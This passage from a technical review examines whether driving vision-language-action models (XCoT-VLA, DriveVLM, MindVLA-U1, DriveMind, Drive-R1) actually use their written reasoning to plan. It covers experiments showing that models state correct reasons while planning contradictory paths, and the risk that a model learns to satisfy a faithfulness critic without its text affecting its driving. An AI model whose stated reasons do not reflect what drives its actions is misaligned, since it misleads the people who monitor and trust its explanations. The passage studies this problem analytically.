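LCDrive's reasoning is only partly readable. Its proposals can be drawn as paths because they use the same movements as the output. Its predicted scenes have no decoder, which Tan and colleagues name as a limitation. Their published illustrations use the version that receives true positions, so the pictures show those positions and not LCDrive's own predictions.

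FutureSightDrive's image needs no translation and is generated before the path, so a monitor could check it for the pedestrian's box and stop the plan if the box were missing. But the image may show a pedestrian, a red light and a car that has slowed down without indicating whether the car slowed for the pedestrian or the light. Tang and colleagues also warn that a realistic image can misrepresent the geometry or behaviour that safe planning depends on.

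OneVL's developers can run its two decoders to recover a sentence and two future frames, which they propose doing for debugging and safety audits. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) urges researchers to distinguish between language used in training, in planning, and in explanation afterward. OneVL uses its reasoning text for training and optional explanation, and plans with vectors.

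Those explanations are weaker evidence than they appear, because both decoders also receive the current camera image. The frame decoder learned to predict plausible futures from the image alone before the developers connected it to the latent vectors. In the crosswalk scene, the vectors might contain little more than "brake", and the language decoder could detect the pedestrian in the image and generate the reason from that. Its explanation would then be true of the scene but wouldn't describe what the model had computed.

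An experimenter could check this by giving the language decoder the crosswalk image with vectors from an empty road. If the decoder still wrote about yielding to a pedestrian, the explanation would be coming from the image. Passing this test would show only that the vectors contain the reason for braking, not that the path depends on it. Testing that dependence would require changing the vectors before the model generates the path and seeing whether the car still brakes.

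## XPeng and Li Auto: reasoning models in production cars

Researchers at XPeng, a Chinese electric carmaker, chose a form of reasoning between sentences and vectors. Their model writes two to six tokens from a fixed list, each with a human-readable name. *XCoT-VLA* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an executable chain of thought, or XCoT, because the tokens directly condition the trajectory. In the crosswalk scene, the model might write "lane keeping", "decelerate" and "hazard yield". These tokens are quicker to generate than a sentence but less specific, since "hazard yield" doesn't identify the hazard as a pedestrian.

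### From a recorded drive to a few tokens

Software creates most of the training labels from recorded drives in three steps.

1. It measures what the driver did, from three seconds before the chosen moment to six seconds after it. In the crosswalk scene, the car stayed in its lane and slowed to a stop.
2. Several vision-language models receive the scene and this description of the motion, and each explains why the driver acted that way. The software sorts their explanations into fixed categories and keeps the reason with the most agreement.
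3. Rules convert the action and the reason into tokens in a standard order. The main manoeuvre comes first, then any change of speed, then the traffic rule or hazard. Without a standard order, one decision could have several equally good labels.

These labels are again rationalizations in Kim and colleagues' sense. An odd explanation is less likely when the models agree, but they could all make the same plausible mistake.

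The models explain the driver's action from the scene at the moment of decision, which should prevent the causal confusion that NVIDIA found in older datasets. But the description of the motion covers the next six seconds. If a child appeared four seconds later and the driver braked, the models would still have to attribute the braking to something in the earlier scene. NVIDIA's annotators can mark a cause as unobserved, but XPeng describes no such option.

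The full training set has about 3.6 million samples. Software labelled 3.1 million of them in this way, and people labelled another 200,000 that involve more complicated interactions. The remaining 320,000 are lane changes, which were labelled by applying simple rules to the recorded path.

### Shared attention and separate networks

Each layer of a transformer applies self-attention, then a feed-forward network that processes each vector separately. XCoT-VLA uses the same attention mechanism for all the vectors but divides them between two feed-forward networks. The Reason network processes the images, the text, the car's state and the reasoning tokens. The Control network processes 24 trajectory queries, which are learned placeholder vectors, one for each quarter second of a six-second path.

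Because attention covers all positions, a trajectory query can draw on both the "decelerate" token and the pedestrian's pixels. Flow matching then produces an acceleration and a change of heading for each of the 24 steps, and software adds up the steps to get positions. A car at 10 m/s with an acceleration of −2 m/s² in the first step would slow to 9.5 m/s and move forward 2.44 metres during that step.

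During training, the trajectory queries receive the correct reasoning tokens instead of the model's own predictions. As in Alpamayo-R1, those tokens are derived partly from the driver's future path, so relying on them can help the decoder predict that path. XPeng's paper doesn't report a test of how much the decoder depends on them, such as replacing "decelerate" with "keep speed" and measuring how far the predicted path moves.

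### What the tokens improved

He and colleagues compared four versions of the model in open-loop tests. The table lists forward and sideways errors separately, in metres.

| Reasoning | Ordinary driving, average forward error | Ordinary driving, average sideways error | Lane changes, final sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.645 | 0.261 | 1.616 |
| Sentences | 1.438 | 0.280 | 0.769 |
| Compact tokens without paired actions and reasons | 1.374 | 0.251 | 0.710 |
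| XCoT | 1.323 | 0.216 | 0.648 |

XCoT reduced the final sideways error in lane changes by 60%, compared with 52% for reasoning in ordinary sentences. Most of the gain therefore came from adding reasoning of some kind rather than from the XCoT format. Some of it may also have come from training on the reasoning labels, since no tested version trained on them but drove without writing reasoning tokens. The paper does not specify whether the version without reasoning was trained on the extra lane changes.

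Another experiment makes the size of the gain uncertain. XCoT's final sideways error was 1.211 m without additional navigation data and 1.112 m with it. The model without reasoning had the same four errors, to four decimal places, as in the main lane-change test, although the paper warns against comparing the two sets of results. If both experiments used the same test scenes, XCoT's improvement could be 31% instead of 60%.

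Forward error matters more at a crosswalk, where the car has to stop in time, and the results for it are mixed. It fell by 20% in ordinary driving, but in the navigation experiment XCoT alone raised it slightly, from 1.822 to 1.842 m. In a third experiment, on training stability, it rose from 1.300 to 1.333 m. That experiment does support having two separate feed-forward networks, because without the separation the average forward error over the first two seconds rose from 0.28 to 1.17 m.

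The case for speed is clearer. XPeng allows 83 ms per plan, enough for 12 plans a second. The team estimates that on an H100 processor, six XCoT tokens take 39 to 66 ms, depending on the length of the input, while 80 tokens of ordinary text take 279 to 307 ms. At 10 m/s, a car travels at most 66 cm during the XCoT reasoning and about 3 metres during the text reasoning. A shorter text explanation could also fit within the 83 ms. One of 17 tokens, the average for Alpamayo 1, would take about 74 ms with the shortest input. These estimates cover only the reasoning step and assume a data-centre processor, so they don't show how fast the model would run in a car.

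XPeng also proposes a form of GRPO that samples several token sequences, generates a path from each and rewards the sequences that lead to good paths. The trajectory decoder stays fixed, but any improvement could come from changes in image processing as well as from better reasoning, because the Reason network does both. He and colleagues acknowledge that training this network changes what the trajectory queries receive from the images. They report no results for this stage and no closed-loop or road tests of the model.

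### What XPeng's customers have

XPeng has had what it calls its second-generation VLA in customers' cars since March 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏第二代VLA迎首次重大升级* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng. The first major update, XOS 6.3.0, began its full rollout on 22 September. The Ultra and Ultra SE versions of XPeng's cars get the complete model, as 凤凰网科技's *小鹏汽车：第二代VLA全新版本9月面向Ultra和Ultra se车型开启推送* (2026) reported before the release. Max versions, which have less computing power, get a smaller model distilled from the same system.

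Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that the model in the car has 3.5 times as many parameters as before and that, according to XPeng, response speed has increased by 300%. A component called Infini-VLA retains 30 seconds of information about the road, which could help with a pedestrian who has disappeared behind a parked van. Another, X-Foresight, predicts the movements of other road users up to six seconds ahead. A car could have this kind of memory and prediction without generating any reasoning.

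None of these announcements mentions XCoT, and the XCoT paper names no car or software version. The model in the paper may be part of the shipped system, a candidate for a later one, or a separate research project. Similarities in design aren't enough to show which. *小鹏第二代VLA大模型重大升级* (闫, 2026) describes the shipped model as a mixture that divides its capacity among tasks such as city driving and parking, while XCoT-VLA divides its processing between reasoning and control, whatever the task.

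On 30 November 2026, XPeng presented TuringPAI, a way to run its second-generation VLA on an older NVIDIA chip, the Orin-X. Sia (2026) reports in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* that a conventional vision-language model with billions of parameters needs several seconds per run on that chip. TuringPAI starts with a small visual encoder that learned from a larger one. The encoder's first layers find edges and outlines and compress the images. Later layers relate regions to each other, such as a pedestrian and the road. A set of learned queries then extracts the most important features from seven cameras and several moments in time, which shortens the language model's input.

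XPeng also adapted its inference software to the chip, and claims the combination gives a speedup of up to 40 times. The savings described come from handling images and computation more efficiently, so whether the Orin-X version generates reasoning tokens remains unclear. Sia gives no date for releasing this version to customers whose cars have two Orin-X chips.

### Li Auto's slow reasoner and fast planner

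Li Auto, another Chinese carmaker, started from DriveVLM-Dual, the research design in which a slow vision-language model occasionally produces a rough trajectory and a faster conventional planner refines it.

Suppose the slow model in the crosswalk scene needs half a second, and the pedestrian is still on the kerb when it starts. Its rough trajectory may continue at 10 m/s. By the time that trajectory is ready, the car has moved 5 metres and the pedestrian has stepped onto the road. The fast planner has newer images and can brake anyway. This protects the pedestrian from outdated reasoning, but the final path may not match the slow model's stated reason.

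Li Auto finished rolling out a two-part system of this kind to customers in October 2024. *能看AI推理过程的端到端自动驾驶，理想在走一条前所未有的路* (泽南, 2026), a republished test report from about January 2025, describes the system. The fast part takes sensor data and outputs a trajectory, with no handwritten rules in between. The slow part is DriveVLM, which Li Auto says makes the decisions in scenes too complex for the fast model, such as T-junctions, restricted bus lanes and roadworks. The report does not describe how those decisions reach the fast model, so the production system may not pass on a rough trajectory as the research design did.

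### Reasons on the driver's screen

In January 2025, Li Auto added a live display of what it calls the AI's reasoning. Its three panels differ in how closely they relate to the car's path.

| Panel | What the driver sees | Relation to the path |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end model | Candidate trajectories, with the chosen one in blue and the others in grey | The planner's own output |
| Attention | A heat map over the camera image, with warmer colours for areas that Li Auto describes as more influential | A summary of the planner's processing |
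| Vision-language model | Text about the scene and the recommended decision | Output from a separate model |

The blue line is the most direct evidence of what the car is about to do, but it doesn't explain why. The heat map might be red around the pedestrian, which suggests this area matters. But like Alpamayo-R1's attention weights, the heat map can't show what information the planner used from that area or whether the car would have driven differently without it.

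The text is harder to classify. On an ordinary stretch of road, the fast model drives while another network generates the text in parallel from the same scene, so the text can describe the road accurately and still have no effect on the path. At a T-junction, where DriveVLM makes the decision, the text may correspond to something the planner receives, but it could also be a description generated for the driver while the planner gets a separate signal. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a driver can't tell whether the text is only commentary or a reason that changed the car's behaviour.

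### Mach VLA and the role of language

In June 2026, Li Auto presented a newer system, Mach VLA. 光锥智能's *理想汽车再进化，“全栈”是超越特斯拉的唯一路径* (2026) describes it as a single multimodal model that replaces separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. Its total response time of 280 ms includes the response of the chassis, so it isn't comparable with the 160 to 190 ms that NVIDIA reports for Alpamayo 2 Edge, which covers only the step from images to trajectory. It is unclear whether Mach VLA still displays written reasoning.

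In *32问理想AI转型*, 国仁 and 颐圣 (2026) asked Li Auto whether its driving model still has the "L" in VLA. Zhan Kun, who leads the company's work on foundation models, answered that language is certainly present but that a vision-based model makes more sense for driving. Zhan called language an important source of intermediate supervision, which could mean that it shapes the model during training, as in OneVL, without the model having to generate text while driving.

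Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), from Li Auto, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University, measured how much writing text helps a different model. In *MindVLA-U1*, they trained one network that can generate text before the path, after it or not at all. The table shows its rater feedback scores, described earlier, on Waymo's rare-event dataset. The times are from an H200, another data-centre processor.

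| Text before the path | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.74 | 103 ms |
| Fixed template | 7.82 | 108 ms |
| Generated for the scene | 7.83 | 2,594 ms |

Generating about 81 tokens for each scene raised the score by only 0.01 over a fixed template. A car at 10 m/s would travel 26 metres while the tokens are generated, almost the whole distance to the crosswalk. The template itself added 0.08 without any analysis of the scene, so most of the small total benefit can't come from such analysis. However, the generated text consists of answers to questions about the scene, and chain-of-thought explanations might help more. Huang and colleagues left training on those for later work.

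When MindVLA-U1 generates its text after the path, the text is only a commentary and cannot have influenced the path. The researchers suggest this mode for inspecting why the car chose a manoeuvre. A sentence that the same network puts on a screen could therefore be either an input to the path or a later summary of it, and people might not be able to tell which from the wording alone.

The model has a more direct connection between language and motion in the form of an intent token, which can be "left", "right" or "straight". At each step of flow matching, the network estimates how to change the path twice, once with the intent and once without it. It then combines the two estimates:

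guided estimate = estimate without intent + s × (estimate with intent − estimate without intent)

If the network estimates one number in the path as 0.2 without the intent and 0.5 with "left", a strength s of 2 gives 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8, which pushes the path further left than the network would otherwise have gone. In one published example, the researchers kept the scene fixed and changed only the intent token, and the paths spread out in different directions.

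Using the model's predicted intent raised the average score from 7.83 to 7.92, but supplying the correct intent from the dataset left it at 7.83. The version with predicted intents also represented them in an improved way, which may explain the difference. The three intents are of little use in the crosswalk scene, because "straight" is correct whether the car brakes or hits the pedestrian. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't learn about stopping and yielding from these labels.

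Reinforcement learning had a larger effect, raising the score on the validation scenes to 8.20. This was above the recorded human drivers' 8.13, but the model had been trained with the same score as its reward. On the official test scenes it scored 7.87, which the paper calls the highest reported, although Poutine had already scored 7.99.

### Safety figures and drivers' understanding

Both companies publish safety figures, but these don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Li Auto counted 17,273,307 avoided risks up to 14 June 2026, of which it classed 55,671 as major. It doesn't give the distance driven alongside the count, so the count can't be turned into a rate, and the count also covers the company's earlier systems. XPeng claims a 20-fold improvement in overall safety for its September update. 闫's article, which carries a notice that it may be company publicity, attributes this to a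 combination of better prediction, a larger model and faster responses, but doesn't define the safety measure.

Intervention rates would be more useful, because they measure how far a car drives before a person has to take over. Li Auto predicted in early 2025 that its cars would reach about 500 km per intervention within two years, once the training data grew to 20 million video clips. It based that forecast on more data and gave no separate estimate for DriveVLM. To measure how much reasoning contributes, a company would have to drive the same routes with the same software and switch only the reasoning on and off.

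泽南 was nervous when first turning the system on but soon relaxed, and felt less distant from the car after seeing how it made decisions. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't show that the display helped the driver predict what the car would do or take over at the right moment. A fluent explanation could even delay a takeover. If the screen shows "yield to the pedestrian" while the planner continues at 10 m/s, a driver who trusts the text may wait too long to brake. A study could test for this by comparing reaction times with the display on and off in scenes where the text doesn't match the planned path.

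### The dispute over VLAs and direct end-to-end models

Chinese carmakers and engineers disagree about whether driving models should use language. In this debate, "end-to-end" usually means a model that goes directly from sensor data to driving, without language. *VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (2026), an article in the Chinese automotive newspaper 中国汽车报, sets out the arguments.

Supporters of direct models say that having fewer stages reduces delay and leaves fewer places where information can be lost, and that a model trained on many human drives can learn a natural driving style. Critics say these models need huge amounts of good data, handle meaning and logic poorly, and are hard to diagnose after a mistake.

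Supporters of VLAs expect language to help with unfamiliar scenes, passenger requests and explanations. Critics argue that adding a language module doesn't produce a system designed for driving, and that the result may not be reliable enough. The explanations may also be unfaithful, in which case an engineer who uses them to find a fault may look in the wrong place.

Xie Yan, Li Auto's chief technology officer, makes a stronger case for language in the interview with 国仁 and 颐圣. Xie asks how a car should respond to an ostrich or an elephant on the road. Touching the ostrich might do little harm, while hitting the elephant could overturn the car. A model with only vision and action would need examples of both, but language models already contain knowledge about animals the car has never encountered. Xie expects this to matter more as carmakers work on the last few percent of situations.

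The argument supports giving the model that knowledge, but the car may not need to write it out while driving. MindVLA-U1 starts from a vision-language model and scores nearly as well when it generates no text. On the same validation scenes, MindVLA-U1 with predicted intents scored 7.92 and RAP-DINO, a direct model without language, scored 7.91. Neither approach has a clear lead there, though the 479 recorded segments behind these averages may include few situations as strange as Xie's elephant.

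## DriveMind: the same planner trained with and without reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model with and without reasoning to find out whether it needs reasoning. They also trained versions without camera images or without priors. The version with neither reasoning nor images drove about as well as the complete one.

### A dataset in four separable parts

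The DriveMind dataset has about 50,000 samples from nuPlan's recorded drives. Each sample has four separate parts, so that researchers can remove any of them before training.

- The images come from eight cameras at a single moment.
- The priors are text: the car's current position and velocity, its motion over the past three seconds, and a navigation point on the road ahead.
- The reasoning covers lanes, traffic lights, signs, weather and nearby road users, and ends with a driving decision.
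- The trajectory gives the car's position and velocity every 0.2 seconds for the next three seconds.

In the crosswalk scene, a model without images would receive only the information that the car is going straight at 10 m/s, while a model without priors would receive pictures of the pedestrian but not the car's speed.

GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning from nuPlan's annotations. For the driving decision, it also received the driver's future path and an instruction to write as if it were predicting. The decisions are therefore rationalizations in Kim and colleagues' sense and, like Alpamayo-R1's labels, contain information about the path the model has to learn. Human reviewers checked 5,000 samples and sent back two of them.

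Most of the models start from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The test used up to 2,800 nuPlan scenarios, 200 from each of 14 types. nuPlan's closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and works like the PDMS. The score is zero if the vehicle collides with a road user, leaves the road or fails to make progress. Otherwise it is a weighted average of scores for driving direction, time to collision, compliance with the speed limit, progress and comfort.

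### What happened when each part was missing

The table gives the results at three seconds.

| Training data | Closed-loop score | Collisions | Distance error (ADE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.38 | 2.15% | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning | 92.60 | 2.55% | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning or images | 92.54 | 2.45% | 0.32 m |
| No past motion | 87.93 | 5.09% | 0.78 m |
| No past motion or current state | 81.32 | 5.27% | 2.04 m |
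| No priors at all | 79.19 | 6.58% | 2.26 m |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, changed the score by about 0.2 points. Removing the priors lowered it by 13 points and tripled the collision rate, even though that model still received images and generated reasoning.

The complete model did have the fewest collisions of the six, but the gap between 2.15% and 2.55% is only about 11 collisions in 2,800 scenarios, which could easily be chance. With a different base model, LLaVA-1.6, the version with images and reasoning had a higher collision rate (3.05%) than the version with neither (2.09%).

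The pattern held in difficult scenes too. In lane changes, turns and other scenarios that Song and colleagues class as hard, the complete model scored 88.56 and the one without reasoning or images scored 88.84. More surprisingly, the model without images, which had no way to detect pedestrians, scored 95.06 in scenarios where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, against 95.27 for the complete model. A waiting car has probably slowed or stopped already, so a planner can do well by repeating what the car has just been doing. The crosswalk scene is harder for such a planner because a steady 10 m/s doesn't indicate that the car should brake.

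### How to plan a path without looking

In one sample from DriveMind, the car's path can be estimated from the text alone. The car is following a gentle left-hand curve through a drop-off area at a forward speed of 3.71 m/s, while drifting to the right at 0.10 m/s. Three seconds later, the human driver is 9.82 metres ahead and 1.89 metres to the left.

1. Keeping the current velocity puts the car 11.13 metres ahead and 0.30 metres to the right, an error of about 2.6 metres.
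2. The past motion shows the rightward drift shrinking from 1.27 to 0.10 m/s over three seconds. Continuing that trend puts the car 1.46 metres to the left and reduces the error to about 1.4 metres.
3. The prompt also gives the lane's speed limit, 3.24 m/s. Slowing steadily to that speed reduces the error to about 0.7 metres.

None of these steps uses an image or a reason. The trained model without images averaged a final error of 0.98 metres on the test, so it may have learned similar steps. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on an easy cue that usually predicts the right answer rather than on the evidence its developers wanted it to use.

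The problem predates driving VLAs. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied it on nuScenes, where 73.9% of the data is straight driving. The paper's Ego-MLP, the small camera-free network that EMMA only narrowly beat, receives just the car's velocity, acceleration, turning rate and a driving command. Its average error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 0.46 m for UniAD, two well-known planners that use cameras.

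They then replaced VAD's images with blank ones, which left it unable to detect anything but raised its path error only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. Halving the speed it received, with the images intact, raised the error to 3.19 m. VAD writes no reasoning, so the shortcut comes from the data and the inputs, whether or not a planner includes a language model.

The planners' ranking also depends on the measure. Li, Yu and colleagues counted how often predicted paths crossed the edge of the road, and Ego-MLP did worse than both camera-based planners, at 2.93% against 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD. They also trained a simple camera-based planner to recognize road maps. Its error in straight driving roughly doubled, but its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Visual information about the road helped in turns, where recent motion was a poor guide, but turns make up only 13% of the test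 scenes, so the benefit didn't show in the average.

### Reinforcement learning did not repair the link

Song and colleagues also tried GRPO, because rewarding good paths might teach a model to reason in ways that lead to them. They used 1,000 samples and rewarded accurate positions and speeds, as well as the correct output format.

| Model | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
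| Untrained | 36.99 | 31.50 | 9.87% |
| GRPO only | 84.51 | 77.84 | 6.22% |
| GRPO only, no priors | 55.44 | 27.84 | 20.41% |
| Fine-tuned with reasoning | 92.38 | 92.56 | 2.15% |
| Fine-tuned with reasoning, then GRPO | 91.74 | 92.25 | 2.45% |

GRPO greatly improved the untrained model when it had priors. Without priors, GRPO made the open-loop score and collision rate much worse than the untrained model's, but it raised the closed-loop score by 18 points and reduced the distance error. The paper's statement that performance fell well below the untrained model's is therefore true only of the first two measures. GRPO slightly lowered the score of the model that could already reason.

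These runs are a weak test of whether reinforcement learning can connect a model's reasoning to its planned path, because no reward depended on whether the two agreed. A model could earn the maximum reward by extrapolating the vehicle's past motion and writing any text in the right format. NVIDIA's agreement reward for Alpamayo-R1 at least compared the text with the path.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for mentioning relevant traffic lights, signs and road users within 20 metres. The trained models mentioned more than 70% of them on average, but their paths still swerved widely when the researchers falsified the car's speed. Describing the scene better evidently did not make the models' planning depend on the things they described.

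Training in two stages made little difference either. One model first learned to write reasoning and then to plan from the input and its own generated text. It scored 91.45 in closed loop with priors and 74.62 without them.

### Contradicting the decision

The experiments so far compare models trained differently. Manalu and colleagues point out that such comparisons show whether learning to reason improves planning, but not whether a given model's path depends on its text. In the earlier crosswalk example, models A and B brake equally often, but only model A's braking depends on its text.

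A revised version of Song and colleagues' paper includes a test that comes closer. They replaced the model's stated driving decision with a contradictory one and let it continue to the trajectory. The closed-loop score barely changed, from 92.38 to 92.17. If the trajectories had followed the false decisions, many cars would have accelerated when they should have braked, and the score should have fallen sharply. The model therefore resembles model B.

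However, the score is a coarse measure. It would hardly change if a path moved by half a metre without causing a collision or leaving the road. Measuring the distance between the two paths would reveal smaller effects, and Manalu and colleagues tested four released models this way.

In another test, the researchers paired the priors with images from a different scene. Planning scores stayed high, so this model seems to make little use of its images or its stated decision.

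### Falsifying the speed and mirroring the past

Two further tests changed the priors. The first added a false sideways velocity equal to a tenth of the car's speed. This shifted the end of the planned path sideways by 8.71 metres for the reasoning model trained with GRPO, and by 7.58 metres for a version of OmniDrive, another driving model. Both distances are more than the width of two lanes in many cities.

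Simple extrapolation can't account for that much movement. At 15 m/s, about the highest speed in nuPlan, the false velocity would be 1.5 m/s, which would carry the car 4.5 metres sideways in three seconds. The models may have treated the sideways motion as the start of a turn. That would be understandable, because images from a single moment show where the car is pointing but not how it is moving, so they can't fully rule out a false velocity. But the lane in those images should have kept the path on the road.

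In one example, the car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby, and the model's text correctly gave both as reasons to stay stopped. After the researchers added a false sideways velocity, the text stayed correct but the planned path moved sideways.

The second test kept the current speed unchanged and mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so a car that had come from the left appeared to have come from the right. Both models consistently reversed the direction of their planned manoeuvre. The reasoning model often still wrote a correct argument for turning left, then planned a right turn.

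In these cases, the written reason was not enough to determine the path. A system that monitored only the text would have approved a manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

### Where the model's attention went

Song and colleagues also measured attention in the reasoning model trained with GRPO. They added up the attention weights for all the trajectory tokens and calculated what share went to each part of the sequence.

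| Part of the sequence | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Priors | 11.5% | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.1% | 21.1% | 19.4% |

The rest went to other text in the sequence. The images' share rose to 11.5% in the final layer while the model wrote its reasoning, so the reasoning seems to draw on the images more than the path does.

The paper concludes from these figures and the scores without images that the model relies almost exclusively on priors for planning. The attention figures alone don't support such a strong claim. The reasoning received a fifth of the attention in the final layer, and more than the priors did in the other two layers. In the published sample, however, the priors are much shorter than the reasoning, so they receive far more attention per token.

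As with Alpamayo-R1's decoder, attention is weak evidence of cause, because a token's effect also depends on its value vector and a word in the reasoning can carry details from the images. The experiment with contradictory decisions is better evidence because it changed the text and measured the effect on the driving.

### How far the hypothesis reaches

Song and colleagues used these results to propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that the reasoning a driving model learns in training is "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of its plan. They describe the disconnect as fundamental to current training methods. Their evidence is strong for the models they trained, but several features of the experiment made the planner more likely to ignore its reasoning.

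The longest tests here last only three seconds, while a standard nuPlan simulation lasts 15. A car at 10 m/s needs three seconds to reach a pedestrian 30 metres away, so in the crosswalk scene a model that kept its speed would arrive just as the test ended. It would lose 5 of the 21 points in the weighted average, those for time to collision, but could still score about 76. In a slightly longer test, it would hit the pedestrian and score zero.

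Planners that copy recent motion do much worse in longer simulations. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested a small network that received only the car's current state. It scored 69 in nuPlan's open-loop test but 50 in closed loop. Adding two seconds of past motion raised the open-loop score to 72 and lowered the closed-loop score to 34. In closed loop, small errors accumulated as the network extrapolated from its own mistakes instead of a human's driving. The learned planner with the best closed-loop score, 73, received no information about the car's own motion. These planners and scenarios differ from those in DriveMind, but the contrast with DriveMind's score of 92.54 after three seconds suggests that the short test largely fails to show how much worse a planner drives without images.

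The other road users also followed their recorded movements, whatever the model did. A model that stays close to the human driver's path finds the same gaps in traffic that the driver found, so it doesn't have to work out whether another car will give way.

Even a good driver would do badly without the priors. The images come from a single moment, so they don't show the car's speed, and without the navigation point a driver wouldn't know which way to turn. Scores drop more in hard scenes than in simple ones, by 17 points compared with 7, which Song and colleagues treat as a sign that the model relies more on shortcuts when driving is difficult. But many of the hard scenes are turns and lane changes, where speed and route matter most to any planner.

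Every pair of models that differs only in reasoning had the priors, which nearly solve the task by themselves. The researchers also don't report results for the main model with both priors and reasoning removed, so we don't know whether reasoning helps when the model can't rely on priors. The closest substitute is OmniDrive, which learned detection, planning and other tasks separately, without reasoning that leads to the plan. Without priors it scored 79.69, about the same as the reasoning model's 79.19. This suggests that reasoning didn't help much there either, although the two models differ in other ways.

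The training was also fairly light. It used about 50,000 samples and LoRA, which adjusts a model through small added matrices instead of changing all its weights. AutoVLA found no advantage from reasoning below 50,000 samples and a benefit with more. Alpamayo-R1, trained on far more reasoning data, improved on a version that learned only the path. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fine-tuned larger models, but report that GPT-4o showed the same disconnect without any driving training, so size alone may not remove it.

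Their findings also don't show where the connection fails. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) observes that earlier work on this shortcut doesn't show whether a model failed to represent a hazard or represented it without that affecting the action. The red-light example suggests the second, since the text described the light correctly. Better perception would fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires changing how the model learns to plan.

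### Drive-R1 and other attempts to reduce the shortcut

In *Drive-R1*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) independently found the same shortcut. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to predict nuScenes trajectories without reasoning. When they removed the images at test time, its average error fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.56 m.

Their remedy was to train the model in three stages. It first learned from 3 million questions and answers about driving scenes. It then learned to plan from a mixture of examples, some with reasoning and some with only a trajectory. Finally, GRPO rewarded accurate paths and correct meta-actions in the reasoning, and penalized repetition. The table gives results on 799 test samples.

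| Training | Distance error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no reasoning | 0.59 m | 0.22% |
| Driving questions, no reasoning | 0.45 m | 0.16% |
| Driving questions, reasoning in every planning example | 0.56 m | 0.27% |
| Driving questions, mixed examples | 0.41 m | 0.11% |
| Driving questions, mixed examples and GRPO | 0.37 m | 0.10% |

Training with reasoning in every example made planning worse, much as reasoning did for AdaThinkDrive in simple scenes. Mixing examples with and without reasoning reduced the error by 4 cm compared with no reasoning, and GRPO reduced it by another 4 cm. The driving questions produced the largest gain, 14 cm. The collision rates are too low to rank the models, because 0.10% of 799 samples is less than one collision.

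Li, Tian and colleagues argue that training on reasoning makes the model use its images. They concede that after training on the driving questions alone, the gap between planning with and without images was still narrow. They don't report the same test for the finished model, so its lower error could come from better use of the images or from better extrapolation of past motion. The results they report in detail are all from open-loop tests on nuScenes, where extrapolation works well. Running the finished model with blank images would help show which explanation is right.

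Other projects have tried to make the reasoning more faithful. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training labels from the constraints, safety checks and scores that a rule-based planner used to produce each path. SimLingo's commentary labels have a similar origin. Both approaches are limited because a model can copy the explanation and still choose its path from the priors.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) puts faithfulness into the reward instead. Its version of GRPO combines the distance error with a score from a learned critic that judges whether the reasoning is faithful, so a model can't get the full reward by driving well alone. The method depends on the critic, since a model could learn to write text that the critic accepts without using that text to plan. *VLADriveBench* (2026) examines whether reasoning shapes the action in closed-loop driving,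 where a copied path has more time to go wrong.

For future work, Song and colleagues propose two ways to remove the shortcut from the training data. One set of examples would keep the text the same but change the images so that they require different paths, and a model that ignored the images would make errors. For the crosswalk scene, both examples would give a speed of 10 m/s and a route straight ahead, but only one image would show a pedestrian. Another set would pair a scene with priors from elsewhere, and training would penalize the model for producing the path those priors suggest.

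## CausalDriveBench: causal questions and counterfactual trajectories

The DriveMind experiments showed that a model can describe a red light correctly and still plan a path that doesn't account for it. A model can also describe a scene correctly but fail to identify which parts of it matter. In September 2026, researchers at Fastcode AI, Renesas and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi published *CausalDriveBench*, a benchmark for this second weakness (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026). They asked 13 models 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes and had them plan 1,000 trajectories for altered versions of those scenes.

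### A light, a pedestrian and a parked car

In the paper's opening example, a car approaches an intersection where the traffic light is green. A pedestrian is near the crosswalk, and another car is parked on the right shoulder. The light, the pedestrian and the parked car are all visible, but they affect the approaching car differently.

- The green light is active, because the car proceeds on account of it. An object is active if its absence over the last two seconds would have changed the car's current speed, acceleration or heading.
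- The pedestrian is dormant. They don't affect the car now, but could do so within half a second through a single realistic move, such as stepping onto the crosswalk.
- The parked car is a distractor, with no plausible way to affect the car in that time.

The dormant category excludes some things a careful driver would consider hazards, such as a pedestrian standing by the crosswalk facing away from the road, or a parked car whose door might open. It is also the hardest category to label. When two people labelled 50 samples independently, their agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.63 for dormant objects, compared with 0.91 for distractors.

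The questions come in four levels. The last three follow the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

| Level | Example for this scene | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | What is allowing the car to proceed? | The green light |
| Association | The parked car is in view as the car proceeds. Is it the reason? | No |
| Intervention | If the light turned red now, would the car have to respond? | Yes |
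| Counterfactual | The car did proceed. Would it have done so if the light had been red? | No |

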